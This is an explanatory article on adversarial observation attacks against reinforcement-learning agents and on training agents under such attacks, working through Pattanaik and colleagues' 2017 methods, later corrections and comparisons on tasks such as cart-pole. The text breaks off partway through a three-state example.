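# Adversarial training and worst-percentile objectives for reinforcement learning agents

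## Agents, observations and robustness

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The agent acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, and after each action it faces a new situation and receives a numerical reward. Engineers use the method to play games, control robots and manage energy systems. But agents built on neural networks can be brittle, and a change in the network's input that no person would notice sometimes makes a competent agent fail.

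One response is adversarial training, in which researchers construct harmful changes and continue training the agent under them. Another is to change the goal, so that the agent maximises its average result over the worst fraction of outcomes instead of all of them. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) combined the two in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*. They trained agents on false observations and then tested them under changed physics, such as a heavier cart. It is not obvious that training on false observations should help an agent cope with changed physics, and explaining why requires some terms.

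### Balancing a pole on a cart

A hinge without a motor joins a pole to a cart, and the agent must keep the pole upright by pushing the cart. In the standard implementation, Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the state (a full description of the environment at one moment) consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. At each step, the agent pushes left or right with a fixed force and earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps.

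The observation is what the agent receives. In the plain cart-pole task it equals the state, but the two can differ, as when a sensor misreads or when an agent that plays a video game receives screen images instead of the game's internal variables. A policy, written π, is the rule that turns observations into actions or into probabilities of actions. A crude policy for the cart-pole, called the "sum rule" below, adds the pole's angle to its angular velocity and pushes right if the sum is positive and left otherwise.

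The return is the sum of rewards that the agent collects in one episode, usually discounted:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Pattanaik and colleagues set it to 0.99 for the cart-pole. At that value, a full 500-step episode has a discounted return of about 99.3, and a 50-step episode has a discounted return of about 39.5. The undiscounted returns are 500 and 50, so it matters which kind of return a paper reports.

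The critic is a learned function Q(s, a) that estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. It can learn from single steps because true values satisfy a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there. If the two sides differ, the learner moves the left side towards the right. A critic ranks both good and bad actions, so an attacker can use it too.

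### Two learners

Double deep Q-learning handles tasks with a short list of actions. It modifies the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that outputs one value of Q per action; the agent takes the action with the highest value. The learner stores its experience in a replay buffer and trains on random draws from it, so that consecutive and therefore similar steps do not dominate. A second network, the target network, supplies the estimate for the next state. It is a copy of the main network that the learner refreshes only now and then, which keeps the training target from moving at every update. Plain DQN takes the maximum over estimated values, and a maximum favours whichever estimate happens to err upwards. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, worked out the size of this bias for a state where all m actions are equally good and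 the errors are uniform between −1 and 1: it is (m − 1)/(m + 1), or a third of a unit with the cart-pole's two actions. In their version the main network picks the next action and the target network values it:

training target = r + γ Q_target(s′, argmaxₐ Q_main(s′, a))

The cure is partial, as *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) points out. The target network is, after all, an older copy of the main one.

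Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) handles continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint. Finding the best of infinitely many actions would need a separate optimisation at every step, and dividing the range into discrete settings scales badly. An arm with seven joints and only three settings per joint already has 2,187 actions. In *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) therefore trained two networks. The actor maps the observation directly to an action, and the critic scores that action. The critic learns from a replay buffer much as in DQN. The actor learns by the chain rule, which multiplies how the score changes with the action by how the action changes with the actor's weights. Target copies of both networks are updated slowly towards the originals, and random noise on the actor's output makes the agent try new actions.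 The method solved more than 20 simulated physics tasks with the same settings. On the harder tasks, the critic's estimates were less accurate even where the policy was good, which also affects any attack that relies on the critic.

### Three things that can go wrong

An agent can receive false observations, encounter physics that differ from those in training, or have its actions disturbed. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) model these as separate modules in *Robust Gymnasium*, a collection of more than sixty test tasks. They complain that designers usually build a policy to withstand only one of these problems.

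In the cart-pole task, a false observation might be a sensor reading of one degree to the right when the pole leans one degree to the left. The error does not affect the pole itself, so it does harm only if it changes the agent's decision, as Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*.

Changing the physics leaves the agent's readings correct but alters the effect of its actions. The usual constants, which the OCaml software library *fehu* reproduces, are a cart of mass 1.0, a pole of mass 0.1, a force of 10 and a time step of 0.02 seconds. With the pole upright and at rest, one push changes the cart's speed by about 0.2 metres per second. Doubling the cart's mass reduces that change to about 0.1, so a policy that learned its timing on the lighter cart under-corrects. With a disturbance on the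 action, the motor delivers a different push from the one the agent chose, while the readings stay correct and the masses stay the same.

External forces, such as wind or a tap on the pole, count as changes to the physics. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) distinguishes them from parameters like mass and friction, which most studies hold fixed within an episode.

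A policy can be robust to one of these and not to another. False observations of any size have no effect on a policy that ignores its input and alternates left and right, but that policy will drop the pole even without a disturbance. The sum rule's decision at a given reading does not depend on the cart's mass, but an error of 0.05 in each of its two inputs can reverse the push when the true sum is within 0.1 of zero, as it often is when the pole is well balanced.

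Experiments with trained agents are messier. Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, trained four kinds of agent on a cart-pole with continuous pushes and no disturbances from the test set. They then disturbed the readings, the pushes or the top of the pole. Overall the agents coped best with disturbed pushes. One of them, trained with the common algorithm PPO, kept an almost ideal return under a constant error of up to 5 newtons in its push. Yet the order depended on the shape of the disturbance. A two-step jolt to the pushes or the pole caused dramatic failures, while the same kind of jolt to the readings had no significant effect even at very high values. A repeating sawtooth error in the readings quickly took every agent's return to zero. (Reading errors come in metres and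 radians and push errors in newtons, so "coped best" has no common scale behind it.)

Two of the four methods trained agents against an adversary that applied destabilising forces, and these agents did about as well as those trained with the other two methods. Glossop and colleagues also tried adding random noise during training. Noise on the dynamics helped slightly, and only when the test noise was also high. Noise on the observations reduced the return to nearly zero.

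The same pattern appears with deliberate attacks, which random noise imitates poorly. Schott and colleagues describe work by Erdem and Üre (2025) in which agents trained against attacks on observations alone, or on actions alone, stayed vulnerable to an adversary that split its attack between the two. Training with one kind of disturbance can even make an agent less robust. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) reports that, in a classic control problem due to John Doyle, adding more random disturbance to the system during training leaves the controller with smaller safety margins.

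### Observation attacks and the set B(s)

An observation attack changes what the agent observes and leaves the true state untouched. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the standard formal version. At each step:

1. The environment is in its true state s.
2. The adversary picks an observation ŝ from a permitted set B(s).
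3. The agent acts on ŝ, drawing its action a from π(a | ŝ).
4. The environment moves to the next state according to s and a, and the reward likewise depends on the true states and the action. The false ŝ enters only through a.

Their example is a car with an inaccurate GPS reading: the error does not move the car, but a route planned from the wrong place can end in a wall. Without a limit on the adversary the problem becomes trivial, so B(s) contains only observations near the truth. The usual choice is a ball around s:

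B(s) = { ŝ : ‖ŝ − s‖ ≤ ε }

The radius ε is the perturbation budget. What it permits depends on the norm, the measure of size between the double bars. For a perturbation with components δ₁, …, δ_d, the two common norms are

- l2: √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), the ordinary straight-line length;
- l-infinity: the largest |δᵢ|, so that every component may change by up to ε at once.

Under the l-infinity norm, an attacker can shift both inputs of the sum rule by ε and move the sum by 2ε. Under the l2 norm, the combined length of the two shifts can be at most ε, so the sum can move by at most about 1.41ε. The gap widens with the number of inputs d, because shifting every input by ε produces a perturbation of l2 length ε√d. That length is 2ε for the four numbers of the cart-pole and 168ε for an agent that receives four video frames of 84 by 84 pixels.

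The effect of a perturbation budget ε depends as much on the units of the observations as on the norm, so a value of ε means little without both. In unscaled cart-pole observations, an error of 0.1 is small for the cart's position, but for the pole's angle, which the simulator measures in radians, it is almost half the tilt that ends the episode. Pattanaik and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling each state to between 0 and 1 before applying an l2 budget.

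An agent can be vulnerable to false observations even without a neural network. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) computed an exact optimal policy for a small grid world and let an adversary report a neighbouring square in place of the agent's own. The agent repeatedly ran into a trap and never reached its goal.

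In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is always optimal. The 2020 paper had already proved that, under the strongest observation attack, a policy may do better by randomising, and there may be no memoryless policy that is best in every state. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) argues that memory can help because a sequence of false observations may contain patterns that a single one does not. For example, if a pole seems to jump several degrees in a fiftieth of a second with almost no angular velocity, an agent that remembers the previous observation has reason to suspect an attack.

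### From image classifiers to game-playing agents

The attacks came from computer vision, where researchers already knew that tiny changes to an image could make a classifier mislabel it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one gradient computation to find such changes. It shifts every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. Each shift is tiny, but thousands of them add up. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, one type of network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. Training on altered images reduced this to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size left it between 86% and 91%. This difference is the basic argument for training on chosen perturbations instead of random ones.

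Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied the method to agents playing four Atari games. A game frame has no correct label, so they treated the agent's preferred action as correct and computed the gradient from that. An l-infinity budget of 0.001, again with pixels from 0 to 1, often cut the return by half or more, even though it is less than one brightness level in an 8-bit image. Agents trained with DQN were more vulnerable than those trained with two other algorithms. The cart-pole has four inputs rather than thousands, so it was unclear how far the explanation from images would apply to tasks like it.

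### The max-min objective

Robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers for imperfectly known systems, offers a definition of what a robust agent should do. Let M be a fixed set of models or disturbances, and let J(π, m) be the expected return of policy π under member m of that set. The max-min objective is

max over π of [ min over m in M of J(π, m) ]

The inner minimum finds the member of M that gives a policy its lowest return, and the outer maximum picks the policy for which that lowest return is highest. If M is the set of cart masses from 0.5 to 2.0, the solution is the policy with the highest return at its own worst mass. This worst-case return does not depend on how often that mass occurs, whereas the worst-percentile return does, because it averages over a fraction of outcomes.

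The result depends heavily on the choice of M. If M is too small, the guarantee covers little of what will happen in practice. Schott and colleagues warn that if M is far too large, the solution drifts towards choosing all actions with equal probability, because no particular behaviour works everywhere.

For observation attacks, M contains every rule that picks ŝ from B(s). Solving the inner minimum means finding the false readings that most reduce the agent's return over the rest of the episode, including through the effect of each wrong action on later states. Solving this exactly is infeasible for most tasks, so practical attacks use an easier search, one step at a time, for an observation that leads the agent to an action with a low value under the critic.

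## Finding harmful observations by random search and by gradients

An attacker who can alter only the observations has to work out which alterations will do damage. Pattanaik and colleagues used the agent's own critic for this. By their definition, an attack is any perturbation that raises the probability of the worst action, meaning the action with the lowest Q value in the true state:

a_w = argminₐ Q(s, a)

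Image classification has no such ranking, because any wrong label counts as a success for the attacker. The definition applies only to agents that learn a value function, and it assumes that training has brought Q close to its optimal values.

### The worst action and the second-best action

The earlier attack by Huang and colleagues has the weaker aim of lowering the probability of the agent's preferred action, regardless of which other actions become more likely. Suppose an agent has three actions, worth 10, 9 and 0 in the true state, and chooses among them at random with the probabilities in the first row below. The attacker can apply either of two perturbations.

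| | Action worth 10 | Action worth 9 | Action worth 0 | Average Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 9.25 |
| Perturbation A | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 8.85 |
| Perturbation B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 6.90 |

An attacker who wants to make the best action unlikely will choose A. But the agent loses only 0.40 points on average under A, because nearly all of the probability taken from the best action goes to one that is just a point worse. It loses an average of 2.35 points under B, even though the best action remains the most likely.

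The gradients behave in the same way. A DQN agent always takes its top-ranked action, and a tiny change to the input almost never alters that choice, so the gradient of the choice is zero nearly everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore converted the Q values into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes π(a) proportional to exp Q(a). They did this only to compute the attack. If a* is the preferred action, its log-probability falls fastest in the direction

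Σ_b π(b) [∇Q(b) − ∇Q(a*)]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the observation and b runs over all actions. Each alternative counts in proportion to its current probability. With Q values of 10, 9 and 0, the softmax probabilities are about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.00003, so the second-best action has some 8,000 times the influence of the worst one.

Pattanaik and colleagues replaced this loss with the cross-entropy between the policy and a distribution that puts all its weight on the worst action. For such a distribution the cross-entropy is simply

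J = −log π(a_w | ŝ)

and the direction that reduces it fastest is

∇Q(a_w) − Σ_b π(b) ∇Q(b)

The worst action now enters with full weight, however unlikely it is.

They also state a theorem that minimising J gives the optimal attack, where "optimal" means maximising π(a_w), the probability of the worst action. This follows because the logarithm is an increasing function, so minimising −log π(a_w) is the same as maximising π(a_w). By their definition, a perturbation that changed the probabilities in the table to 0.93, 0.01 and 0.06 would qualify as an attack because it makes the worst action slightly more likely, even though the average Q would rise to 9.39. The definition also ignores whether the agent's behaviour changes. If the agent always takes its most likely action, perturbation A changes that action but B has no effect. In practice these cases do little harm to the method, because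 both of the paper's main algorithms check each candidate with the critic before using it.

### The naive attack

The simpler algorithm uses no gradients. Against a double DQN agent it works as follows:

1. Take the agent's preferred action in the true state s and record its value under the target network. This is the score to beat.
2. Draw a noise vector u with each component uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, and form the candidate observation sᵢ = s + εu.
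3. Find the action that the agent would take on seeing sᵢ, which is the action with the highest value under the main network at sᵢ.
4. Look up the target network's value for that action at s, not at sᵢ.
5. If this value is lower than the lowest score so far, keep the candidate and its score.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been n draws, then show the agent the last candidate kept.

When the attack targets DDPG, the actor provides the action in step 3 and the critic provides the score in step 4. If no draw leads to a worse action, the attacker can leave the observation unchanged, though the pseudocode does not cover this case.

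Step 4 carries the idea. An action's consequences follow from the true state, so that is where the critic must score it.

The cart-pole has only two actions, so the first draw that reverses the push is as bad as any later one. With more actions, or continuous ones, further draws can keep finding worse observations.

To use this method, the attacker needs only a critic and a way to compute the agent's action for any observation. The policy can be a black box and need not be differentiable.

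### How far random draws reach

If a fraction p of the allowed region is harmful, the probability that n independent draws hit it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Pattanaik and colleagues sampled 200 times per attack when they trained agents on attacked observations. If a harmful region fills 1% of the allowed space, an attacker with 200 draws has about an 87% chance of hitting it. If the region fills only 0.1%, the chance drops to about 18%, and the attacker needs about 2,000 draws to bring it back to 87%.

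Under the sum rule for the cart-pole, which pushes right when the pole's angle plus its angular velocity is positive, p can shrink quickly. Suppose the attacker can shift each of the two readings by up to 0.05. If the true sum is 0.02, about 32% of random shifts reverse the push. If the true sum is 0.09, only 0.5% do, because both shifts must be close to −0.05. In that case, 200 random draws have about a 63% chance of including at least one that reverses the push. An attacker who knows the rule can lower both readings by 0.05 without searching.

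More inputs make the problem much worse. Take a rule that adds up d inputs, and suppose that the decision flips once the sum moves by half of the largest amount the budget permits. With uniform noise on every input, the chances are:

| Inputs | Draws that flip the decision | Chance of a flip in 200 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | nearly 100% |
| 4 | 4.2% | nearly 100% |
| 8 | 0.6% | 71% |
| 12 | 0.1% | 18% |
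| 16 | 0.02% | 3% |

The effects of random shifts mostly cancel out. A harmful perturbation needs most of its components to push the same way, which becomes rarer as the number of components grows. For an agent that receives four video frames of 84 by 84 pixels, moving every pixel in the harmful direction changes the sum of these effects about 290 times as much as a typical random perturbation does.

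A neural network is not a sum, of course, and its harmful regions may be larger or smaller than these. But tests on robots point the same way. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked a simulated four-legged robot with 34 inputs. Random noise cut its average reward per step by 1.5%, and a single gradient step with the same budget cut it by 13%. (Their random attack did not use a critic to choose among draws, so the naive attack might have done better.)

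### The gradient-based attack

The gradient-based algorithm keeps the final check and replaces the blind draws. For a double DQN agent:

1. Record the value of the preferred action, as before.
2. Pass the target network's Q values through the softmax, compute the loss J for the worst action, and differentiate it with respect to the observation.
3. Divide the gradient by its l2 length, which leaves a direction g of length 1.
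4. Draw a random step length t between 0 and 1 and form the candidate s − tεg.
5. Find the induced action, score it at the true state, and keep the candidate if its score is the lowest so far.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until there have been n draws.

The paper's pseudocode lists ε as an input but omits it from step 4, so the step as written ignores the budget. The naive attack's noise reaches only ε/2 in each coordinate, so its largest possible perturbation has an l2 length of ε√d/2, where d is the number of coordinates in the observation. This is exactly ε for the cart-pole task, which has four coordinates, and about 0.71ε for the mountain car task, which has two. With more than four, it exceeds the l2 budget. If the code matched the pseudocode, the two attacks did not always have the same limit on perturbation size.

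After step 3, the attacker searches along a line instead of through a d-dimensional region, and the draws determine only how far to move along it. A full-length step is not always best, because the gradient describes the network only near s. For example, the worst action might rank highest at 40% of the budget but not at larger steps. Two hundred draws cover the line densely regardless of the number of inputs, but no number of draws will find harmful observations that lie off it.

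The best direction also depends on the norm. It is the normalised gradient under an l2 budget and the sign of each gradient component under an l-infinity budget. Huang and colleagues also tried an l1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. The attacker then makes large changes to the few inputs with the largest gradients. In the video game Pong, this produced a fake ball below the real one. The l1 attacks lowered returns the most of the three but were also the easiest to see.

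Pattanaik and colleagues also describe a variant called the SGD-based attack, after stochastic gradient descent. It takes as many successive gradient steps as the other attacks take samples, then shows the agent the resulting observation. It recomputes the direction at each step, so it can follow a curved path, but it never checks whether the final observation induces a bad action.

All the gradient methods need a network to differentiate. An attacker who doesn't have the agent's weights can use a substitute network. Huang and colleagues computed gradients on separately trained policies for the same game and used the resulting images to attack the target agent. These attacks were weaker than attacks with full access, and weaker still when the substitute was trained with a different algorithm from the target's, but they still lowered the return significantly in most games.

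### Continuous actions and the gradient error

With continuous actions there is no list from which to pick the worst one, so the loss is the critic's value itself. The attacker looks for an observation ŝ that makes Q(s, π(ŝ)) as low as possible, where π is the actor. The DDPG version of the algorithm computes a gradient, normalises it, draws step lengths and checks the candidates, just as in the discrete case. The gradient that Pattanaik and colleagues give for it is

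∇ₛ Q(s, π(s)) = ∂Q/∂s + (∂Q/∂a)(∂π/∂s)

Zhang and colleagues pointed out in their 2020 paper that this is the wrong gradient. The term ∂Q/∂s measures how the value changes when the true state changes, and an observation attack leaves the true state where it is. In effect, the formula differentiates Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)) and so looks for observations that resemble bad states. The attacker should instead differentiate Q(s, π(ŝ)) with s held fixed, which leaves only

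(∂Q/∂a)(∂π/∂ŝ)

A one-dimensional example shows the difference. Let the actor be π(s) = s, and let the critic be

- Q(s, a) = 2s − (a − s)² if a is below s,
- Q(s, a) = 2s − 4(a − s)² if a is above s.

The ideal action equals the state, and overshooting costs four times as much as undershooting by the same amount. The budget is 0.1.

The uncorrected gradient is computed from Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)) = 2ŝ, which has a slope of 2 everywhere, so the attacker lowers the observation to s − 0.1 to reduce the value. The agent then undershoots by 0.1 and loses 0.01. It would have lost 0.04 if the attacker had raised the observation by 0.1. The critic check correctly selects the most harmful candidate, but all the candidates lie below s, so the agent still loses only a quarter of what it could.

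In this example, the corrected gradient is zero at ŝ = s because the agent takes the ideal action there, so the attacker needs a random start. From s + 0.01, the slope of Q(s, π(ŝ)) is −0.08, so descending Q moves ŝ up to s + 0.1, where the loss is 0.04. From s − 0.01, the slope is +0.02, so descending Q moves ŝ down to s − 0.1, where the loss is only 0.01. Half of all starts therefore end at the weaker attack. If the attacker tries five starts and compares the results with the critic, it finds the stronger attack about 97% of the time.

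This applies beyond the example, because DDPG trains the actor to choose the action with the highest Q value, and the slope at an interior maximum is zero. In practice, the actor is never exactly at the maximum, so the gradient is usually small but not zero. Normalising it then turns a weak and possibly unreliable signal into a full-sized step.

Zhang and colleagues take several steps and hold the state fixed throughout:

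sᵏ⁺¹ = sᵏ − η · proj[ ∇ Q(s⁰, π(sᵏ)) ]

Here s⁰ is the true state, the gradient is with respect to sᵏ, η is a step size, and "proj" is the projection that enforces the budget. They report that the corrected form was more successful, and note that the original algorithm scores its candidates at the true state, so the error affects only the direction of search. The short version that Pattanaik and colleagues published in 2018 still contains the old gradient. Their attack on discrete actions avoids this problem if the worst action stays fixed at the one for the true state, because only the policy's response then varies with ŝ.

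More recent work uses the correction routinely. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, attack an agent that controls a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah. They block the gradient through the critic's state input, so that it flows only through the actor, and take one normalised step of the chosen length. The formula has no random start, so it works only if the actor's action differs at least slightly from the one that maximises the critic's value.

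### The 2017 comparison

Pattanaik and colleagues compared four attacks: the gradient-based one, the naive one, the unchecked descent and the method of Huang and colleagues. They used two tasks, cart-pole and mountain car. In mountain car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They attacked double DQN agents and agents that used an older kind of function, a radial basis function (RBF) network, which computes Q as a weighted sum of smooth, bell-shaped bumps placed at fixed points across the state space.

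The gradient-based attack lowered returns the most, followed by the naive attack. The unchecked descent and the method of Huang and colleagues lowered them less.

The critic check separates the two stronger attacks from the two weaker ones, which lack it. Even undirected noise with a check beat gradient descent without one. The worst-action loss cannot explain the cart-pole result, because with two actions, making the best one less likely is the same as making the worst one more likely. Both gradient formulas above reduce to a positive multiple of ∇Q(a_w) − ∇Q(a*), so both attacks start in the same direction apart from the choice of norm. Mountain car has three actions (push left, push right or coast), so the choice of loss could matter there, but the experiment did not test the loss and the check separately.

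The RBF learners were more resilient than the double DQN agents on both tasks. Pattanaik and colleagues suggest that this is because the neural networks use units whose output is piecewise linear, which may make the learned function change abruptly, so that a small change in the observation leads the agent to a bad action. That is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. The RBF learner for the cart-pole divided each input into just three bins, and a function that coarse may be unable to change its decision over a short distance, even if it isn't smooth. The plots also set the return without an attack to 1, so readers can't tell from them whether the RBF learners were as good as the neural networks to begin with.

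More recent results do not always repeat the 2017 ranking. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, tested double DQN agents on a small two-dimensional map with rewards of 10 at the goal, −10 at bombs and −1 per step. A ten-step gradient attack that lowered the value of the best action reduced the mean return only from 4.08 to 4.06, while a search that drew 32 candidates and scored each by Q(s, π(ŝ)), much like the naive attack, reduced it to −20.75.

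The gradient attack changed the chosen action in 28% of the states that the agent visited, but most of the new actions were evidently harmless, as with perturbation A in the table above. A grid search showed that the action could be changed in 47% of the states. The experiment favours random search because the gradient attack was not aimed at the worst action and because, with only two inputs, 32 random draws cover the allowed region well. It does not show how random search would compare with a gradient attack aimed at the worst action.

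On the cart-pole, Venkatesh and colleagues found that scoring the random draws did not help the attacker. The attack could change each raw coordinate by up to 0.05, which is almost 3 degrees for the pole's angle. Without an attack, the agents earned the maximum return of 500. One random draw per step lowered the mean return to 290.9, and the best of 32 scored draws lowered it to 300.1. With five agents and standard deviations above 160, the two results are indistinguishable. One likely reason is that a single wrong push rarely matters when the pole is near balance. The Q values of the two actions are then almost equal, and the critic's ranking of them may be mostly error.

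### When the critic is wrong

The attacks described so far depend on the critic, and Zhang and colleagues list several ways in which it can cause them to fail. The critic may be poorly trained. It may be so sensitive that a small change in the action produces a large, spurious change in Q, and the gradient then follows the critic's error instead of the return. Its gradients may also carry too little information to give a useful direction.

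The critic is also likely to be least accurate for terrible actions, which are the ones the attacker most needs it to identify. Its training data come mostly from the actions that the agent takes, and a good agent seldom takes terrible ones. Suppose three actions are worth 10, 9 and 0, but the critic estimates them at 10, 3 and 5. An attacker who relies on these estimates will push the agent towards the action worth 9, so the agent will lose one point instead of ten. The final check will not catch this error because it uses the same critic or a slightly older copy.

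Some agents have no suitable critic at all. PPO, for example, learns V(s), the value of being in a state, and has no estimate for individual actions. Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack by searching for the observation with the lowest V(ŝ). They warn that this is a poor fit, because an observation that resembles a bad state need not induce an action that is bad in the true one. It is the error of the uncorrected gradient in its purest form. The average returns of their standard PPO agents on three simulated robots were:

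| Robot | Clean return | Random noise | Lowest V(ŝ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 |

The attack worked on one of the three robots and did less than 1% damage, or none, to the other two. Those two agents were still vulnerable, because the attack reduced all three returns to about 1,000 or less when it used a critic trained specially for it.

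Weak gradients can give a similar false impression of safety. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning have smaller input gradients than models trained by supervised learning, and attack directions that are less stable from one step to the next. Both effects weaken gradient attacks, but a harmful observation may still exist within the budget. Random search with a critic check is a second test that takes little compute, at least when there are few inputs.

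Simple attacks like these are still used as baselines. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes uniform noise and two attacks based on the victims' critics. One looks for the highest predicted safety cost, and the other for the highest predicted reward. The second can cause harm because, in a task with safety limits, the most rewarding action may be one that breaks them.

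### What local gradients miss

Even with a perfect critic, these attacks would not be the strongest possible. Q(s, a) estimates the return of an agent that takes action a and then follows its usual policy. If the critic was trained without attacks, this estimate assumes that observations after a are correct, but the attacker will attack again at the next step. For example, a false observation might make the agent either stumble or turn towards a cliff. If it stumbles, it loses 1 point and there are no later effects. If it turns, it loses 0.5 points when its later observations are correct, but another false observation at the edge would lose it 20. A critic-based attack chooses the stumble because the critic's estimate for the turn includes only the 0.5-point loss.

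Zhang, Duan and colleagues make a related criticism of gradient attacks in general. They argue that these attacks treat each step separately, although the damage builds up over an episode, and spread the budget over all the inputs, when only a few may matter. Many of the attacks also try to change the agent's action as much as possible, which may not lower its return much because another action may work nearly as well.

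They illustrated the second point with a simulated four-wheeled robot that had to reach a goal and avoid hazards. When they spread the perturbation evenly over all the inputs, the robot strayed a little but still reached the goal. When they concentrated the same perturbation budget on the inputs for what was in front of the robot, it hit hazards and never reached the goal.

They then built an attack that learns how to divide the perturbation budget among the inputs. The perturbation's direction still comes from the sign of the gradient, computed after adding a little random noise so that the gradient does not vanish. A separate network, trained to reduce the victim's reward over whole episodes, selects which inputs receive most of the perturbation. The table gives the loss in average reward per step on two four-legged robots, with a budget of 0.025 for Aliengo and 0.1 for ANYmal.

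| Attack | Aliengo | ANYmal |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| One gradient step | 13.0% | 20.6% |
| Ten gradient steps | 22.0% | 35.7% |
| Twenty gradient steps | 25.5% | 35.8% |
| Gradient sign with learned weighting | 33.9% | 45.4% |

Repeating the gradient step helps a lot at first, but on ANYmal steps 11 to 20 added almost nothing. Learning where to allocate the budget added roughly another 8 to 10 percentage points to the reduction in reward. Its margin over the best other gradient variant was smaller. On Aliengo that variant already cut the reward by 28.4%, and the two attacks differed by less than the typical variation between episodes.

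The gradient attacks in this comparison used the policy's output rather than a critic, so the results do not measure how well the attack of Pattanaik and colleagues would have done. The complaint that a changed action need not lower the return applies less to their method, which scores every candidate by its estimated return. The complaint about timing applies in full. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues give the example of an agent that can recover from almost any false observation in open terrain, but for which the same interference on a narrow bridge makes crossing virtually impossible. An attack computed one step at a time is not designed to steer the agent towards the bridge.

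## Training the agent on attacked observations

Pattanaik and colleagues built their attack in order to train agents on it. They first trained each agent in the ordinary way, because an attack that relies on the critic is useless until the critic has learned something. This took 50,000 steps for the cart-pole, 40,000 for the mountain car, a million for the hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and two million for the half-cheetah. They then retrained the agent for the same number of steps under the gradient-based attack. Each step of retraining goes as follows:

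1. The environment is in its true state s.
2. The attack searches for a harmful observation ŝ, using the agent's current networks.
3. The agent acts on ŝ.
4. The environment applies that action to s and returns the reward and the next true state.
5. The learner updates its weights by the usual rule of double DQN or DDPG.

The physics stays at its default settings throughout. The attack changes as the networks change, so an observation that fools the agent early in retraining may be harmless later.

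The perturbation budget was 0.03 for the hopper and 0.05 for the half-cheetah, with states scaled to between 0 and 1. The paper gives no budget for the other two tasks. Each attack scores 200 candidate observations, so retraining the hopper requires scoring 200 million.

The retrained agents did better than ordinary ones when the physics changed. Pattanaik and colleagues say that both kinds trained for the same number of steps. If so, the ordinary agents must also have had a second round of training, without attacks, and extra practice can't explain the difference. The comparison doesn't show what the retrained agents learned.

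### What the learner stores

Whether the agent trains on attacked observations depends on step 5 of the pseudocode, which is only to update the weights "according to DDQN algorithm" (or DDPG). The replay buffer stores each time step as a state, action, reward and next state, but it is unclear whether the stored state is the true state s or the false observation ŝ.

If the stored transition contains the true state s rather than the attacked observation, the training target is the usual one, the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the true next state. The attack may have influenced the agent's choice of action a, but the reward and next state are still the real consequences of taking a in s. Q-learning can learn the optimal values from actions chosen by any rule, provided that the agent tries every action in every state often enough. Training therefore still estimates the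 optimal values of the unattacked task, and the attack changes only which states and actions appear in the data.

Attacking the agent's observations during training can be useful because a fooled agent often takes terrible actions, which are otherwise missing from the critic's experience. The critic also trains on states such as a pole that is already leaning badly. But nothing in the update trains the agent to allow for false observations. The same is true of DDPG, which adjusts the actor to raise Q(s, π(s)) at the stored states. If those are the true states, no update corrects what the actor does at the attacked observation ŝ.

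If the record contains the false observation ŝ, the agent learns which action earns the most reward when it sees ŝ, averaged over all the true states that the attack has disguised as ŝ. According to Zhang and colleagues (2021), Kos and Song (2017) and Behzadan and Munir (2017) took this approach by putting attacked video frames into the replay buffers of DQN agents. Behzadan and Munir found that their agents had trouble adapting. On Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the training raised the score under attack from −21 to −5.

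### A three-state example

The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues contains a tiny environment in which both cases can be worked out by hand. It has three states and two actions:

| State | Stay | Move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | reward 0, remain in 1 | reward 1, go to 2 |
| 2 | reward 1, remain in 2 | reward 0, go to 3 |
| 3 | reward 1, remain in 3 | reward 0, go to 1 |

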